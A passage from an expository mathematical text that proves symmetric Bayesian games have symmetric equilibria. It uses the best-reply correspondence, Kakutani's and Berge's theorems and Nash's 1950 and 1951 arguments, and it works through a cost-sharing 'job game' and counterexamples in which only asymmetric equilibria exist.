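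### The strategy set

Let $T$ be the players' common type set and $A$ their common action set. We can leave out any type that has probability zero. A strategy $s$ gives each type $t$ a list of probabilities $s(a \mid t)$, one for each action $a$, that sum to 1. The possible lists for a single type form a simplex whose corners are the actions. A strategy picks one point from each type's simplex, so the set $S$ of all strategies is the product of these simplices.

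This set is bounded because every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. It is closed because limits preserve the equations and weak inequalities that define it. It is convex because averaging two lists of probabilities gives another list of probabilities.

In the job game, a strategy is a pair $s = (x, y)$, where $x$ is the probability that a player acts when her cost is 0.2 and $y$ is the probability that she acts when it is 0.4. So $S$ is the unit square, and its four corners are the pure strategies. We need the version of the theorem that Kakutani derived for arbitrary compact convex sets, because a square is not a simplex.

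A player could instead randomize once, before learning her type, over complete plans such as "act only if the cost is 0.2". The job game has four such plans, so the mixtures form a tetrahedron. But different mixtures can produce the same behavior. Each type acts with probability 1/2 whether the player tosses a coin to choose between always acting and never acting, or between acting only at the low cost and acting only at the high cost. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, noted this redundancy when he analysed a three-player poker game with only high and low cards. He switched to the probabilities of each action in each situation, which he called behavior parameters.

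### The map B

Suppose player 1 uses $r$ while all the others use $s$. Her expected payoff is

$$U(r, s) = \sum_t p(t) \sum_a u_1(a,t)\; r(a_1 \mid t_1) \prod_{j=2}^{n} s(a_j \mid t_j).$$

Any other player $i$ who used $r$ against $s$ would get the same expected payoff as player 1. If we exchange the names of players 1 and $i$, the new type profile has the same prior probability and their payoffs are exchanged too, so each term in player $i$'s sum equals the corresponding term in player 1's.

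The set $B(s)$ consists of the strategies $r$ in $S$ that maximize $U(r, s)$. This maximization varies only the deviator's strategy $r$ and holds everyone else's fixed at $s$. Choosing the best rule for everyone to follow is a different problem, in which we would maximize $U(s, s)$ over $s$.

The two problems have different answers in the job game. If the other player uses $s = (x, y)$, she acts with overall probability $q = (x+y)/2$. Someone with cost $c$ gets $1 - c$ by acting and $q$ on average by waiting, so the payoff from $r = (x', y')$ is

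$$U(r, s) = q + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - q)\,x' + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 - q)\,y'.$$

The best common rule is $(1, 0.6)$, which makes $q = 0.8$ and gives each player 0.74. But this rule is not an equilibrium, because a player with cost 0.4 gets 0.6 by acting and 0.8 by waiting. She could raise her average payoff to 0.8 by never acting at the high cost.

To find best responses, hold $q$ fixed and look at the signs of the two brackets. A type acts if its cost is below $1 - q$, waits if its cost is above $1 - q$, and is indifferent if the two are equal. Hence

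$$B(s) = \begin{cases} \{(1,1)\} & \text{if } q < 0.6, \\ \{1\} \times [0,1] & \text{if } q = 0.6, \\ \{(1,0)\} & \text{if } 0.6 < q < 0.8, \\ [0,1] \times \{0\} & \text{if } q = 0.8, \\ \{(0,0)\} & \text{if } q > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

Each value is a corner or an edge of the square. It is never the whole square, because the two types cannot be indifferent at the same $q$.

In the drawing below, the horizontal axis is $q$, and the vertical axis is the overall probability of acting under a best response to $q$. The hash marks show the best responses, and the dots show the diagonal, where the two probabilities are equal. The two curves meet at O.

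```
 1.0 |#########################               .
     |                        #           .
     |                        #       .
     |                        #   .
 0.6 |                        O
 0.5 |                    .   #########
     |                .               #
     |            .                   #
     |        .                       #
     |    .                           #
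 0.0 |.                               #########
     +-----------------------------------------
      0                      0.6     0.8      1
```

### Why best responses exist and form a convex set

With $s$ fixed, $U(r, s)$ is a continuous function of $r$ on a compact set, so it has a maximum. Therefore $B(s)$ is nonempty.

The set of best responses is convex because $U$ is linear in the deviator's own strategy, so any mixture of two best responses is also a best response. The proof does not need linearity in $s$. $U$ is generally not linear in $s$, because $s$ enters the formula once for each opponent, and $U(s,s)$ is not linear in $s$ either. In the job game, for example, it contains the term $-q^2$.

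The proof still works if the payoff is quasiconcave in $r$ rather than linear, meaning that for each $s$, the strategies $r$ that give at least any chosen payoff form a convex set. *Notes on Equilibria in Symmetric Games* (Cheng, Reeves and colleagues, 2004) uses this weaker condition for symmetric games with infinitely many actions. It shows that such a game has a symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies if the strategy sets are compact and convex and the payoffs are continuous and quasiconcave.

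In a finite Bayesian game, we can also find $B(s)$ one type at a time, because ex ante and interim optimality coincide when every type has positive probability. Each type can mix in any way over the actions with the highest interim payoff, so $B(s)$ is a product of simplex faces, one per type.

### The closed graph and Berge's maximum theorem

The remaining hypothesis concerns what happens to best responses when $s$ changes. The standard tool is the maximum theorem of the French mathematician Claude Berge. Here we need only the case in which the set of available choices is fixed:

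> Let $X$ and $Y$ be metric spaces with $Y$ compact and nonempty, and let $f(y, x)$ be a continuous function of the pair $(y, x)$. Let $v(x)$ be the maximum of $f(y, x)$ over $y$ in $Y$, and let $M(x)$ be the set of points $y$ that attain it. Then $v$ is continuous, and $M$ has nonempty values and a closed graph.

The maximum exists because $Y$ is compact. To show that the graph of $M$ is closed, suppose that $x_k \to x$, $y_k \to y$ and $y_k \in M(x_k)$ for every $k$. Take any rival choice $z$ in $Y$. Since $y_k$ is optimal at $x_k$,

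$$f(y_k, x_k) \ge f(z, x_k).$$

As $k$ goes to infinity, the left side tends to $f(y, x)$ and the right side to $f(z, x)$, so $f(y, x) \ge f(z, x)$. Since $z$ was arbitrary, $y$ belongs to $M(x)$.

Suppose $v$ is not continuous. Then for some $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a sequence $x_k \to x$ with $|v(x_k) - v(x)| \ge \varepsilon$ for every $k$. Choose $y_k$ in $M(x_k)$. By compactness, a subsequence of the $y_k$ converges to some $y$, which belongs to $M(x)$ because the graph of $M$ is closed. Along this subsequence, $v(x_k) = f(y_k, x_k)$ tends to $f(y, x) = v(x)$, a contradiction.

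In *Nash Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) proves the closed-graph part for games in the same way. Berge's full theorem also allows the set of available choices to vary continuously with $x$. We do not need this, because the set of strategies available to a player does not depend on what the others do.

Taking the limit on the right side of the displayed inequality requires only continuity in $x$, because the rival choice $z$ is fixed and only $x_k$ moves. The limit on the left requires joint continuity, because both arguments move at once.

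Separate continuity in each argument is too weak, as the following symmetric two-player game shows. Each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. A player who chooses $y$ when the other chooses $x$ gets $y/2$ plus a bonus. If $x > 0$, the bonus rises linearly from 0 at $y = 0$ to 1 at $y = x/2$, falls linearly to 0 at $y = x$, and stays at 0 for larger $y$. If $x = 0$, there is no bonus. For each fixed $x$, the payoff is continuous in $y$. For each fixed $y$, it is also continuous in $x$, because the bonus is 0 whenever $x \le y$ if $y > 0$, and always 0 if $y = 0$. But the payoff is not jointly continuous at $(0,0)$, because it tends to 1 along the line $y = x/2$ but is 0 at $(0,0)$.

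The unique best response to any $x > 0$ is $x/2$, and the unique best response to 0 is 1. So every set of best responses is a single point, but no point is a best response to itself. The graph contains points arbitrarily close to $(0,0)$ but not $(0,0)$ itself.

In a finite Bayesian game, the function $U(r, s)$ is a polynomial in the probabilities that make up $r$ and $s$, so it is jointly continuous. Berge's theorem with $X = Y = S$ and $f = U$ then implies that $B$ has a closed graph.

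We can check this in the job game near $q = 0.6$. Just below that value the best response is $(1,1)$, and just above it the best response is $(1,0)$. Both belong to $B(s)$ when $q = 0.6$.

### From the fixed point to the equilibrium

Kakutani's theorem now gives a strategy $s^*$ in $B(s^*)$. Since $U$ is the same function for every player, no player can gain by deviating when all others use $s^*$. So $(s^*, \dots, s^*)$ is a symmetric equilibrium, which proves the existence theorem. In *Symmetric n-player games*, Plan (2017) calls $B$ the diagonal best-reply correspondence, because it gives best responses only to profiles in which all players use the same strategy.

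The proof needs symmetry only to go from one player to all of them. Plan's proof shows that player 1's map has a fixed point in any finite game whose players share a strategy set, even if their payoffs differ. Suppose player 2's costs in the job game are 0.7 and 0.9, while player 1's stay at 0.2 and 0.4. Player 1's map does not change, so its fixed point is still $(1, 0.2)$, as computed below. But if player 1 uses that strategy, player 2 gets 0.6 by waiting and at most 0.3 by acting, so he never acts.

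### The equilibria of the job game

None of the four pure strategies is a fixed point of $B$:

| Strategy | Value of $q$ | Best response |
|---|---:|---|
| Always act, $(1,1)$ | 1 | Never act |
| Act only at cost 0.2, $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | Always act |
| Act only at cost 0.4, $(0,1)$ | 0.5 | Always act |
| Never act, $(0,0)$ | 0 | Always act |

The game therefore has no symmetric equilibrium in pure strategies.

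We can find the mixed equilibria by checking the five cases in the formula for $B$. If $q < 0.6$, a fixed point would have to be $(1,1)$, which makes $q = 1$. If $q$ is strictly between 0.6 and 0.8, it would have to be $(1,0)$, which makes $q = 0.5$. If $q = 0.8$, the high-cost type never acts, so $q$ cannot exceed 0.5. If $q > 0.8$, nobody acts and $q = 0$. These four cases are contradictions, so $q = 0.6$. The low-cost type then always acts, so $x = 1$, and $(1 + y)/2 = 0.6$ gives $y = 0.2$. The unique symmetric equilibrium strategy is $s^* = (1, 0.2)$.

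When the other player uses this strategy, the low-cost type gets 0.8 by acting and 0.6 by waiting, and the high-cost type gets 0.6 either way. The high-cost type would therefore do equally well with any probability of acting, but the equilibrium probability is 0.2 because that makes her opponent indifferent when his cost is high. As in the lamp example with known costs, the fixed point lies between two pure best responses, here $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

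The game also has asymmetric equilibria. In one, player 1 always acts and player 2 never does. Player 1 gets 0.8 or 0.6, depending on her cost, and would get nothing by waiting. Player 2 gets 1 by waiting and would get at most 0.8 by acting, so neither can gain by deviating. Swapping the players gives another equilibrium.

There are no other equilibria. If one player acts with probability below 0.6, the other always acts, so the first never acts. If both act with probability at least 0.6, neither probability can exceed 0.6, because the best response to any $q$ above 0.6 is to act with probability at most 0.5.

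In the symmetric equilibrium, each player gets 0.7 on average, and with probability $0.4^2 = 0.16$ nobody does the job. In the asymmetric equilibrium, the player who always acts also averages 0.7, and the other gets 1. The first player's average is the same in both equilibria because always acting is a best response to $s^*$ and gives 0.7 whatever the other player does. In the lamp game, by contrast, the contributor does worse in the asymmetric equilibrium than in the symmetric one.

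### Nash's proofs of 1950 and 1951

John Nash's first existence proof, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), also uses Kakutani's theorem, but applies it to a correspondence on full strategy profiles, with one strategy for each player. In Nash's terms, one profile "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. The correspondence sends each profile to the set of profiles that counter it. This set is always convex, and the correspondence has a closed graph because payoffs are continuous, so some profile counters itself. Nash credited David Gale with suggesting the use of Kakutani's theorem.

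Harsanyi's construction extends this proof to finite Bayesian games, but the proof does not by itself show that a symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium. In the job game, the set of behavioral strategy profiles is a product of two squares, and Nash's correspondence on this set has three fixed points, only one of which is symmetric. Kakutani's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that any fixed point is symmetric.

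We also can't simply restrict the correspondence to symmetric profiles, because the best responses to $(s, s)$ are all the pairs in $B(s) \times B(s)$, and many of these may be asymmetric. Working with $B$ itself avoids this problem because $B$ takes a single strategy as its argument instead of a profile.

In the 1951 paper, Nash replaced the set of best responses with a single adjusted profile, so that Brouwer's theorem was enough. Let $\varphi_{i\alpha}(s)$ be the amount player $i$ would gain by switching from her strategy $s_i$ to her pure strategy $\pi_{i\alpha}$, or zero if she would not gain. Here $s$ is a full profile. Nash's map $\mathcal{T}$ moves each player's strategy towards her profitable deviations:

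$$s_i' = \frac{s_i + \sum_\alpha \varphi_{i\alpha}(s)\, \pi_{i\alpha}}{1 + \sum_\alpha \varphi_{i\alpha}(s)}.$$

This map is continuous, and every equilibrium is a fixed point because all the gains are zero there. Conversely, suppose that a profile is a fixed point. Among the pure strategies that player $i$ uses with positive probability, take one with the lowest payoff. Its payoff is at most her average, so its gain is zero, and the map shrinks its probability unless the denominator is 1. Since the profile is a fixed point, the denominator must be 1, so all of player $i$'s gains are zero. This holds for every player, so the profile is an equilibrium.

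We can apply the map to the job game by treating each type of each player as a separate player, an approach Harsanyi credited to Selten. Suppose both players start at $(1, 0)$, so that $q = 0.5$. The low-cost type has no profitable deviation. The high-cost type gets 0.5 by waiting and would gain 0.1 by switching to acting, so her new probability of acting is $0.1/1.1 = 1/11$. Both players therefore move to $(1, 1/11)$. At $(1, 0.2)$ all the gains are zero, so the map leaves the profile unchanged.

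The players' strategies in this calculation remain identical because the formula involves no choice among several best responses. Nash used this property to prove his second theorem, that every finite game has a symmetric equilibrium point. He defined a symmetry of a game as a relabelling of players and pure strategies that preserves payoffs. A profile is symmetric if no symmetry changes it. Since $\mathcal{T}$ depends only on payoffs, applying a symmetry and $\mathcal{T}$ to a profile gives the same result in either order, so $\mathcal{T}$ maps symmetric profiles to symmetric profiles. These profiles form a compact convex set, which is nonempty because it contains the profile in which every player gives all her pure strategies equal probability. By Brouwer's theorem, $\mathcal{T}$ has a fixed point in this set, which is a symmetric equilibrium.

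As Plan points out, Nash's "symmetric" differs from the modern sense, in which all players use the same strategy. If the game's only symmetry is the one that leaves everything in place, every profile meets Nash's condition, and his second theorem guarantees only that an equilibrium exists. If the players are interchangeable, the equilibrium must be symmetric in the modern sense, and sometimes Nash's condition requires more. Suppose two players each choose left or right and both get 1 if they choose the same side. "Both go left" is a symmetric equilibrium in the modern sense and a fixed point of $B$. But exchanging the labels left and right is also a symmetry, so the only equilibrium that meets Nash's condition is the one in which both players choose each side with probability 1/2.

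According to Plan, Nash never explicitly stated the consequence for games with interchangeable players, although he probably knew it. In 1986, Dasgupta and Maskin called the result well known but included a proof because they could not find a reference. Cheng and colleagues later derived it as a special case of Nash's second theorem.

For a finite game, we can use either $B$ with Kakutani's theorem or $\mathcal{T}$ with Brouwer's. With a continuum of types or actions, we can still define $B$ the same way, but Nash's formula no longer works as written because it sums gains over a finite list of pure strategies.

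## When a symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium

The finite proof used finiteness only to get a compact convex strategy set and a continuous payoff. The same argument therefore gives a more general theorem, with the Fan–Glicksberg theorem in place of Kakutani's:

> Let every player have the same strategy set $S$, a nonempty compact convex subset of a locally convex Hausdorff space. Suppose that any player who uses $r$ while all the others use $s$ gets the payoff $U(r,s)$, where $U$ is continuous on $S \times S$. If the set $B(s)$ of maximizers of $U(\cdot, s)$ is convex for every $s$, then the game has a symmetric equilibrium.

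Becker and Damianov (2006), in *On the Existence of Symmetric Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, proved the existence result for mixed strategies, following Hervé Moulin's use of Kakutani's theorem for pure strategies. Here $S$ is the set of probability measures on a compact action set, so $B(s)$ is automatically convex, as in the finite case.

As in the finite proof, symmetry serves only to turn one player's fixed point into an equilibrium for everyone. The fixed point itself has to come from compactness, continuity and convexity. If one of these fails, a symmetric game may have equilibria but no symmetric one. The examples below have no private information, so they are Bayesian games with one type per player.

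### Pure strategies and nonconcave payoffs

Suppose two firms each choose a research effort between 0 and 1, and a firm that chooses $x$ when its rival chooses $y$ earns

$$u(x,y) = x^2 - 2xy.$$

Effort has increasing returns, and each firm's effort makes the other's less profitable. Since $u$ is convex in $x$, the maximum is always at 0 or 1. These efforts give payoffs of 0 and $1 - 2y$, so the best response is 1 if $y < 1/2$, 0 if $y > 1/2$, and either if $y = 1/2$. This correspondence, which illustrated the need for convex values in Kakutani's theorem, has no fixed point. The only pure equilibria are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, in which one firm does all the research.

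Amir, Garcia and Knauff (2010), in *Symmetry-Breaking in Two-player Games via Strategic Substitutes and Diagonal Nonconcavity*, constructed two general classes of symmetric two-player games that always have pure equilibria but never symmetric ones. They apply their results to models of research, capacity expansion and information provision to explain why identical firms end up different. Hefti (2017) points out in *Equilibria in symmetric games* that a game with decreasing best responses would ordinarily have a symmetric equilibrium, and that the 2010 paper's assumptions exclude it by making the best response jump down across the diagonal.

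The research game does have a symmetric equilibrium in mixed strategies, as Becker and Damianov's theorem implies. If the rival chooses 0 or 1 with equal probability, a player who chooses effort $x$ earns $x^2 - x$ on average. This is largest at 0 and 1, so choosing between them with equal probability is a best response.

Iimura and Watanabe (2012), in *Existence of a pure strategy equilibrium in finite symmetric games*, show that under a discrete form of concavity, a symmetric game with a finite ordered list of actions has a pure equilibrium in which any two players' actions are at most one step apart.

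### Missing actions and jumping payoffs

Allowing mixed strategies does not guarantee a symmetric equilibrium if the action set is not compact or the payoffs are discontinuous. Fey (2012), in *Symmetric games with only asymmetric equilibria*, gave the first examples of symmetric games that have equilibria but no symmetric one, pure or mixed. His examples have compact action sets and discontinuous payoffs. Rachmilevitch (2023), in a sequel of the same title, found examples with continuous payoffs and noncompact action sets.

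One simple game shows both failures. Two players who cannot communicate each choose left, right, or a number $x$ with $0 \le x < 1$. A player who chooses a number gets that number, whatever the other player does. A player who chooses a side gets 1 if the other chooses the opposite side, and 0 otherwise. Payoffs are continuous because left and right are isolated points of the action set, but the set is not compact because the number 1 is missing.

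Naming a number $x$ is never a best response, since naming $(1+x)/2$ always gives a higher payoff. So in equilibrium both players choose sides. Each must also get at least 1, since otherwise she could name a number between her payoff and 1. A payoff of 1 requires the two always to be on opposite sides. Because they randomize independently, this happens only if one always goes left and the other always goes right. The game therefore has exactly two equilibria, and neither is symmetric.

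The values of $B$ in the proof are usually empty. If the other player goes left for certain, the best response is to go right, and vice versa. Against any other strategy, a player can get a payoff as close to 1 as she likes but cannot reach 1, so she has no best response.

If we add the number 1 to the action set and give it a payoff of 1, the set is compact and payoffs are still continuous. Both players naming 1 is then a symmetric equilibrium, because no action ever gives a higher payoff. If we add 1 but give it a payoff of 0, the set is still compact, but the payoff jumps down at 1. Nobody would name 1, and the game again has only its two asymmetric equilibria.

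Symmetric strategies still come arbitrarily close to equilibrium in both of the bad versions, because if both players name $1 - \varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. But these strategies lack a limit. Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, supply such limits by enlarging the set of mixed strategies. Their probabilities must add up over finitely many disjoint sets, but need not add up over infinitely many. Such a probability can give weight 1 to every interval $(1-\varepsilon, 1)$, which no ordinary probability measure can do. A player who uses it gets 1 on average, so it is a symmetric equilibrium strategy in the game above. Khan and colleagues prove that every game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium in these finitely additive strategies. However, no actual random device could carry out the added strategies, except as a limit.

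### Zero-sum games

Unlike symmetric games in general, a symmetric two-player zero-sum game that has an equilibrium always has a symmetric one, whatever its action sets and even if its payoffs are discontinuous.

In a symmetric two-player zero-sum game, let $U(r,s)$ be the payoff from playing $r$ against $s$. Then $U(r,s) = -U(s,r)$, so $U(s,s) = 0$ for every $s$. Let $(\sigma, \tau)$ be an equilibrium. Player 1 could switch to $\tau$ and get $U(\tau,\tau) = 0$, so $U(\sigma,\tau) \ge 0$. Player 2 could switch to $\sigma$ and get $U(\sigma,\sigma) = 0$, so $U(\tau,\sigma) \ge 0$. These two payoffs sum to zero, so both are zero. Since $\sigma$ is a best response to $\tau$, no strategy has a payoff above 0 against $\tau$. Playing $\tau$ against itself gives 0, so $(\tau,\tau)$ is an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, so is $(\sigma,\sigma)$.

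This argument fails with three players, because copying one opponent does not make the whole profile symmetric. *Symmetric zero-sum games with only asymmetric equilibria* (Xefteris, 2015) shows that the conclusion fails too. One example is the three-candidate Hotelling–Downs model, in which candidates compete for votes by choosing positions on a line. Economists and political scientists had been using this model for years, so Xefteris concludes that such games are more than technical curiosities.

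An example that takes less work to verify starts from a three-player game that Plan uses for another purpose. Each player chooses left or right. If all three choose the same side, they get 0. Otherwise the odd one out gets 1 and the other two get $-1/2$ each. Now let players name a number $x$ with $0 \le x < 1$ instead:

- If only one player names a number, she gets $x$ when the other two are on the same side and $x - 3/2$ when they are on opposite sides. The other two share her gain or loss equally, with the sign reversed.
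- If two players name $x$ and $y$, they get $x - y$ and $y - x$, and the third gets 0.
- If all three name numbers, each gets her own number minus the average of the other two.

The game is symmetric and zero-sum, and a larger number always gives a higher payoff than a smaller one, so again nobody names a number in equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for one player to choose left and the other two to choose right. The player on the left gets 1 and would get less from any other choice. Each player on the right gets $-1/2$, would still get $-1/2$ by switching to the left, and would get less by naming a number.

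In a symmetric equilibrium, each player would go left with some probability $p$. The expected payoff would be $(1-p)(1-2p)$ from going left and $p(2p-1)$ from going right, so $p$ would have to be 1/2, and both payoffs would be 0. But against two players who each go left with probability 1/2, naming $x$ has an expected payoff of $x - 3/4$, which is positive for $x$ above 3/4. So there is no symmetric equilibrium.

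Unlike Xefteris's game, some discontinuous location games have a symmetric equilibrium. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) studies one whose payoffs always sum to 1 and jump when players tie. It has a symmetric mixed equilibrium for any number of players if the set of positions is finite or compact Hausdorff, by a theorem of Reny's on discontinuous games. In that equilibrium, each of the $n$ players gets an expected payoff of $1/n$.

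### How much symmetry the proof needs

The earlier definition of a symmetric Bayesian game requires payoffs and the prior to stay the same under every permutation of the players, which is more than the existence theorem needs. Suppose four shops stand around a lake, and each competes only with its two neighbours. Exchanging two adjacent shops changes who competes with whom, so the game fails the definition even though all four shops are in the same position.

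Plan calls a game totally symmetric if every permutation of the players preserves payoffs, and weakly symmetric if, for any two players $i$ and $j$, some payoff-preserving permutation takes $i$ to $j$. Rotations do this for the shops. Weak symmetry is enough for a symmetric equilibrium because every player faces the same decision problem when all their opponents use the same strategy $s$. A payoff-preserving permutation that takes player $i$ to player 1 rearranges $i$'s opponents, but they all still use $s$. In a Bayesian game, the permutations must also preserve the prior.

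Reny proposed a still weaker condition, quasi-symmetry, which compares players only when all their opponents take the same action:

$$u_1(x,y,\dots,y) = u_2(y,x,y,\dots,y) = \cdots = u_n(y,\dots,y,x).$$

This suffices for symmetric equilibria in pure strategies but not in mixed strategies, because opponents who use the same mixed strategy can still take different actions. Reny suggested that it suffices for both, and Plan points out the error. In a small counterexample, three players each choose left or right. A player whose two opponents choose the same side gets 1 for choosing the other side and 0 for joining them. A player whose opponents choose different sides gets 0, except that player 2 gets 1 for choosing left. The game is quasi-symmetric. Player 1 is willing to play a common strategy only if it chooses each side with probability 1/2. But then player 2 gets 3/4 from left and 1/4 from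 right, so she always chooses left. The game is finite and so has an equilibrium, but not a symmetric one. The condition needed for mixed strategies is the displayed equation with $y$ replaced by an arbitrary mixed strategy, and weak symmetry implies it.

Total symmetry is still useful for other purposes. If we fix the strategies of all but two players in a totally symmetric game, the remaining two play a symmetric game with each other. Results that rule out asymmetric equilibria often rely on this property, which Plan shows can fail under weak symmetry.

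Dasgupta and Maskin's faulty condition, $u_i(a) = u_{\pi(i)}(a_\pi)$, errs in the opposite direction, by demanding too much. With three or more players it makes all payoff functions equal, which Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, derives from the fact that permutations do not commute. Applying the faulty condition first with $\pi$ and then with $\tau$ gives

$$u_i(a) = u_{\tau(\pi(i))}(a_{\pi \circ \tau}),$$

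while applying it once with $\pi \circ \tau$ gives

$$u_i(a) = u_{\pi(\tau(i))}(a_{\pi \circ \tau}).$$

So players $\tau(\pi(i))$ and $\pi(\tau(i))$ have the same payoff function. If $\pi$ exchanges players 1 and 2, and $\tau$ exchanges players 2 and 3, then taking $i = 1$ gives $u_2 = u_3$. The same argument works for any other pair.

According to Plan, von Neumann and Morgenstern had warned against this formula in a footnote, and Dasgupta and Maskin's theorems on symmetric games hold under the correct definition. The error therefore matters mainly to people who copy the incorrect definition and use it to check whether their own game is symmetric.

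All of these definitions assume that the players' actions carry the same labels. This leaves out games like Ham's example, matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The game is fair, but exchanging the players preserves payoffs only if we also exchange heads and tails for one of them. In such a game, there is no natural sense in which both players use the same strategy.

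### Infinitely many players

The theorem also assumes finitely many players. Suppose instead that there are countably infinitely many, and that everyone gets 1 if exactly one person volunteers for a task and 0 if nobody does. If two or more volunteer, each volunteer gets $-1$ and everyone else gets 0. Any profile with exactly one volunteer is an equilibrium, but no symmetric equilibrium exists. If everyone volunteers with the same positive probability, then infinitely many people volunteer with probability 1, so each player would do better by not volunteering. If nobody volunteers, any player can gain by volunteering.

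With a large finite number $n$ of players, a symmetric equilibrium does exist, in which each player volunteers with probability about $0.44/n$. As $n$ grows, this probability tends to zero, but the chance that somebody volunteers does not. In the infinite game, if every player volunteers with probability zero, the chance that somebody volunteers is also zero, so no symmetric strategy can match both limits. *Symmetry and approximate equilibria in games with countably many players* (2016), also by Rachmilevitch, contains another symmetric game with countably many players and only asymmetric equilibria.

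In games with a continuum of players, "symmetric equilibrium" usually has a different meaning. Players may have different payoff functions, and an equilibrium is symmetric if those with the same payoff function take the same action. Rath, Sun and Yamashige (1995), in *The nonexistence of symmetric equilibria in anonymous games with compact action spaces*, study such games in which each player cares about her own action and the overall distribution of actions. If all drivers have the same preferences over two equally good roads that get congested, half take each road in equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not symmetric in this sense. If preferences vary so finely that no payoff function belongs to a positive share of the drivers, they can sort themselves by preference instead. Rath and colleagues report that games with preferences this varied have symmetric equilibria if the action set is finite,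 or countable and compact, but not always if it is only compact. The question here is whether players can do without randomizing, which is closer to the existence of pure equilibria in Bayesian games than to the fixed points of $B$.

### Making any game symmetric

Assigning roles at random turns any Bayesian game into a symmetric one. Suppose the original game has $n$ players, type sets $T_i$, action sets $A_i$, prior $p$ and payoffs $u_i$. In the new game, chance draws a type profile from $p$ and, independently, assigns the $n$ roles to the $n$ people, with all $n!$ assignments equally likely. A person given role $i$ learns her role and the type $t_i$, so her type in the new game is the pair $(i, t_i)$. She acts as player $i$ and receives player $i$'s payoff. If the roles have different action sets, each person chooses a list with one action for every role, and only the action for her actual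 role counts.

This game is totally symmetric because all assignments are equally likely. Its types are correlated even if the original game's types were independent, because two people never have the same role.

A strategy in the new game must say what to do in each role with each type. Ignoring the entries that don't count, it is therefore a full strategy profile $s = (s_1, \dots, s_n)$ of the original game. If one person uses $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$ and all the others use $s$, she has each role with probability $1/n$, and the others fill the remaining roles. Her expected payoff is

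$$U(r,s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(r_i, s_{-i}).$$

Each $r_i$ appears in only one term of the sum, so $r$ is a best response to $s$ exactly when every $r_i$ is a best response to $s_{-i}$ in the original game. Therefore $s$ is a best response to itself if and only if $(s_1, \dots, s_n)$ is an equilibrium of the original game. The map $B$ of the new game is Nash's 1950 correspondence on profiles.

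So a theorem that gives symmetric equilibria for symmetric Bayesian games also gives equilibria for asymmetric ones, provided its hypotheses allow the correlation between roles.

However, the construction changes the game. In the game with left, right and numbers, "go left in role 1 and right in role 2" becomes a symmetric equilibrium once the players have roles. In the job game, if one role always acts and the other never does, each player's expected payoff before the roles are assigned is 0.85, compared with 0.7 in the symmetric equilibrium without roles. The players coordinate in these equilibria by using a random label they can observe, so people who have no such label cannot use them.

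### Common interests

If all players in a symmetric game always receive the same payoff, we can find a symmetric equilibrium without a fixed-point theorem. *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation* (McLennan, 1998) uses the fact that, in such a game, it is an equilibrium for everyone to play the strategy that gives the highest payoff when all players use it.

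Let $W(s) = U(s,s)$ be the common payoff when everyone uses $s$, and let $s^*$ maximize $W$ over $S$. A maximum exists if $S$ is compact and $W$ is continuous. Take any other strategy $r$, and let every player switch to the mixture $(1-\varepsilon)s^* + \varepsilon r$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ nobody ends up using $r$, and with probability $n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$ exactly one player does. By symmetry it does not matter which one, so

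$$W\bigl((1-\varepsilon)s^* + \varepsilon r\bigr) = (1-\varepsilon)^n\, U(s^*,s^*) + n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}\, U(r,s^*) + \text{terms of order } \varepsilon^2.$$

The derivative at $\varepsilon = 0$ is $n\,[U(r,s^*) - U(s^*,s^*)]$. It cannot be positive, because $s^*$ maximizes $W$. So $U(r,s^*) \le U(s^*,s^*)$ for every $r$, which makes $s^*$ a best response to itself.

In the job game, the best common rule, $(1, 0.6)$, was not an equilibrium because a player with a high cost preferred to leave the job to the other. It becomes an equilibrium under common interests, where each player receives the sum of both payoffs. Since the other player acts with probability 0.8, acting raises the expected total by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ before costs. A player whose cost is 0.2 therefore prefers to act, and a player whose cost is 0.4 is indifferent, so neither gains by deviating from the rule.

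McLennan applied the argument to elections in which voters want the same outcome but have different information. Condorcet's jury theorem gives conditions under which a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter, assuming that people vote sincerely, meaning as their own information suggests. A voter might do better by voting against her information, so sincere voting need not be an equilibrium. But when sincere voting is a symmetric strategy, the best symmetric strategy does at least as well, and it is an equilibrium. So if sincere voting makes the majority almost certain to be right in large electorates, some equilibrium does too.

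The derivation uses only small changes in $s^*$, so a local maximum of $W$ is enough. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams* (2022) develops this extension and examines when such optima are stable if several players deviate together. They can be unstable, for example when two players each get 1 if they choose opposite sides and 0 otherwise. The best symmetric strategy is a fair coin toss, which gives 1/2, and neither player can gain by deviating alone. But if one chooses left and the other chooses right, each with probability $1/2 + \delta$, their common payoff rises to $1/2 + 2\delta^2$.

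## Infinitely many types: compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs

The general theorem for symmetric games needs a compact convex strategy set $S$ and a payoff $U(r,s)$ that is continuous on $S \times S$. With finitely many types and actions, strategies are points in a Euclidean space, and both properties follow immediately. With a continuum of types, we first have to define convergence of strategies, and definitions that make compactness easier to prove make continuity harder.

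The proof needs a topology with few enough open sets that the strategy set is compact, but enough that the payoffs are continuous. If every set is open, every function is continuous, but only finite sets are compact. If only the empty set and the whole space are open, every set is compact, but only constant real-valued functions are continuous. A suitable topology would guarantee an equilibrium, so none exists for Bayesian games that have no equilibrium.

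### Strategies with no pure limit

Suppose a player's type is uniform on $[0,1]$ and her actions are 0 and 1. Let $s_n$ be the pure strategy of playing the $n$-th binary digit of her type. If we cut the interval into eighths, the first three of these strategies are:

```
 type, by eighths    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
 s_1                 0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1
 s_2                 0  0  1  1  0  0  1  1
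 s_3                 0  1  0  1  0  1  0  1
```

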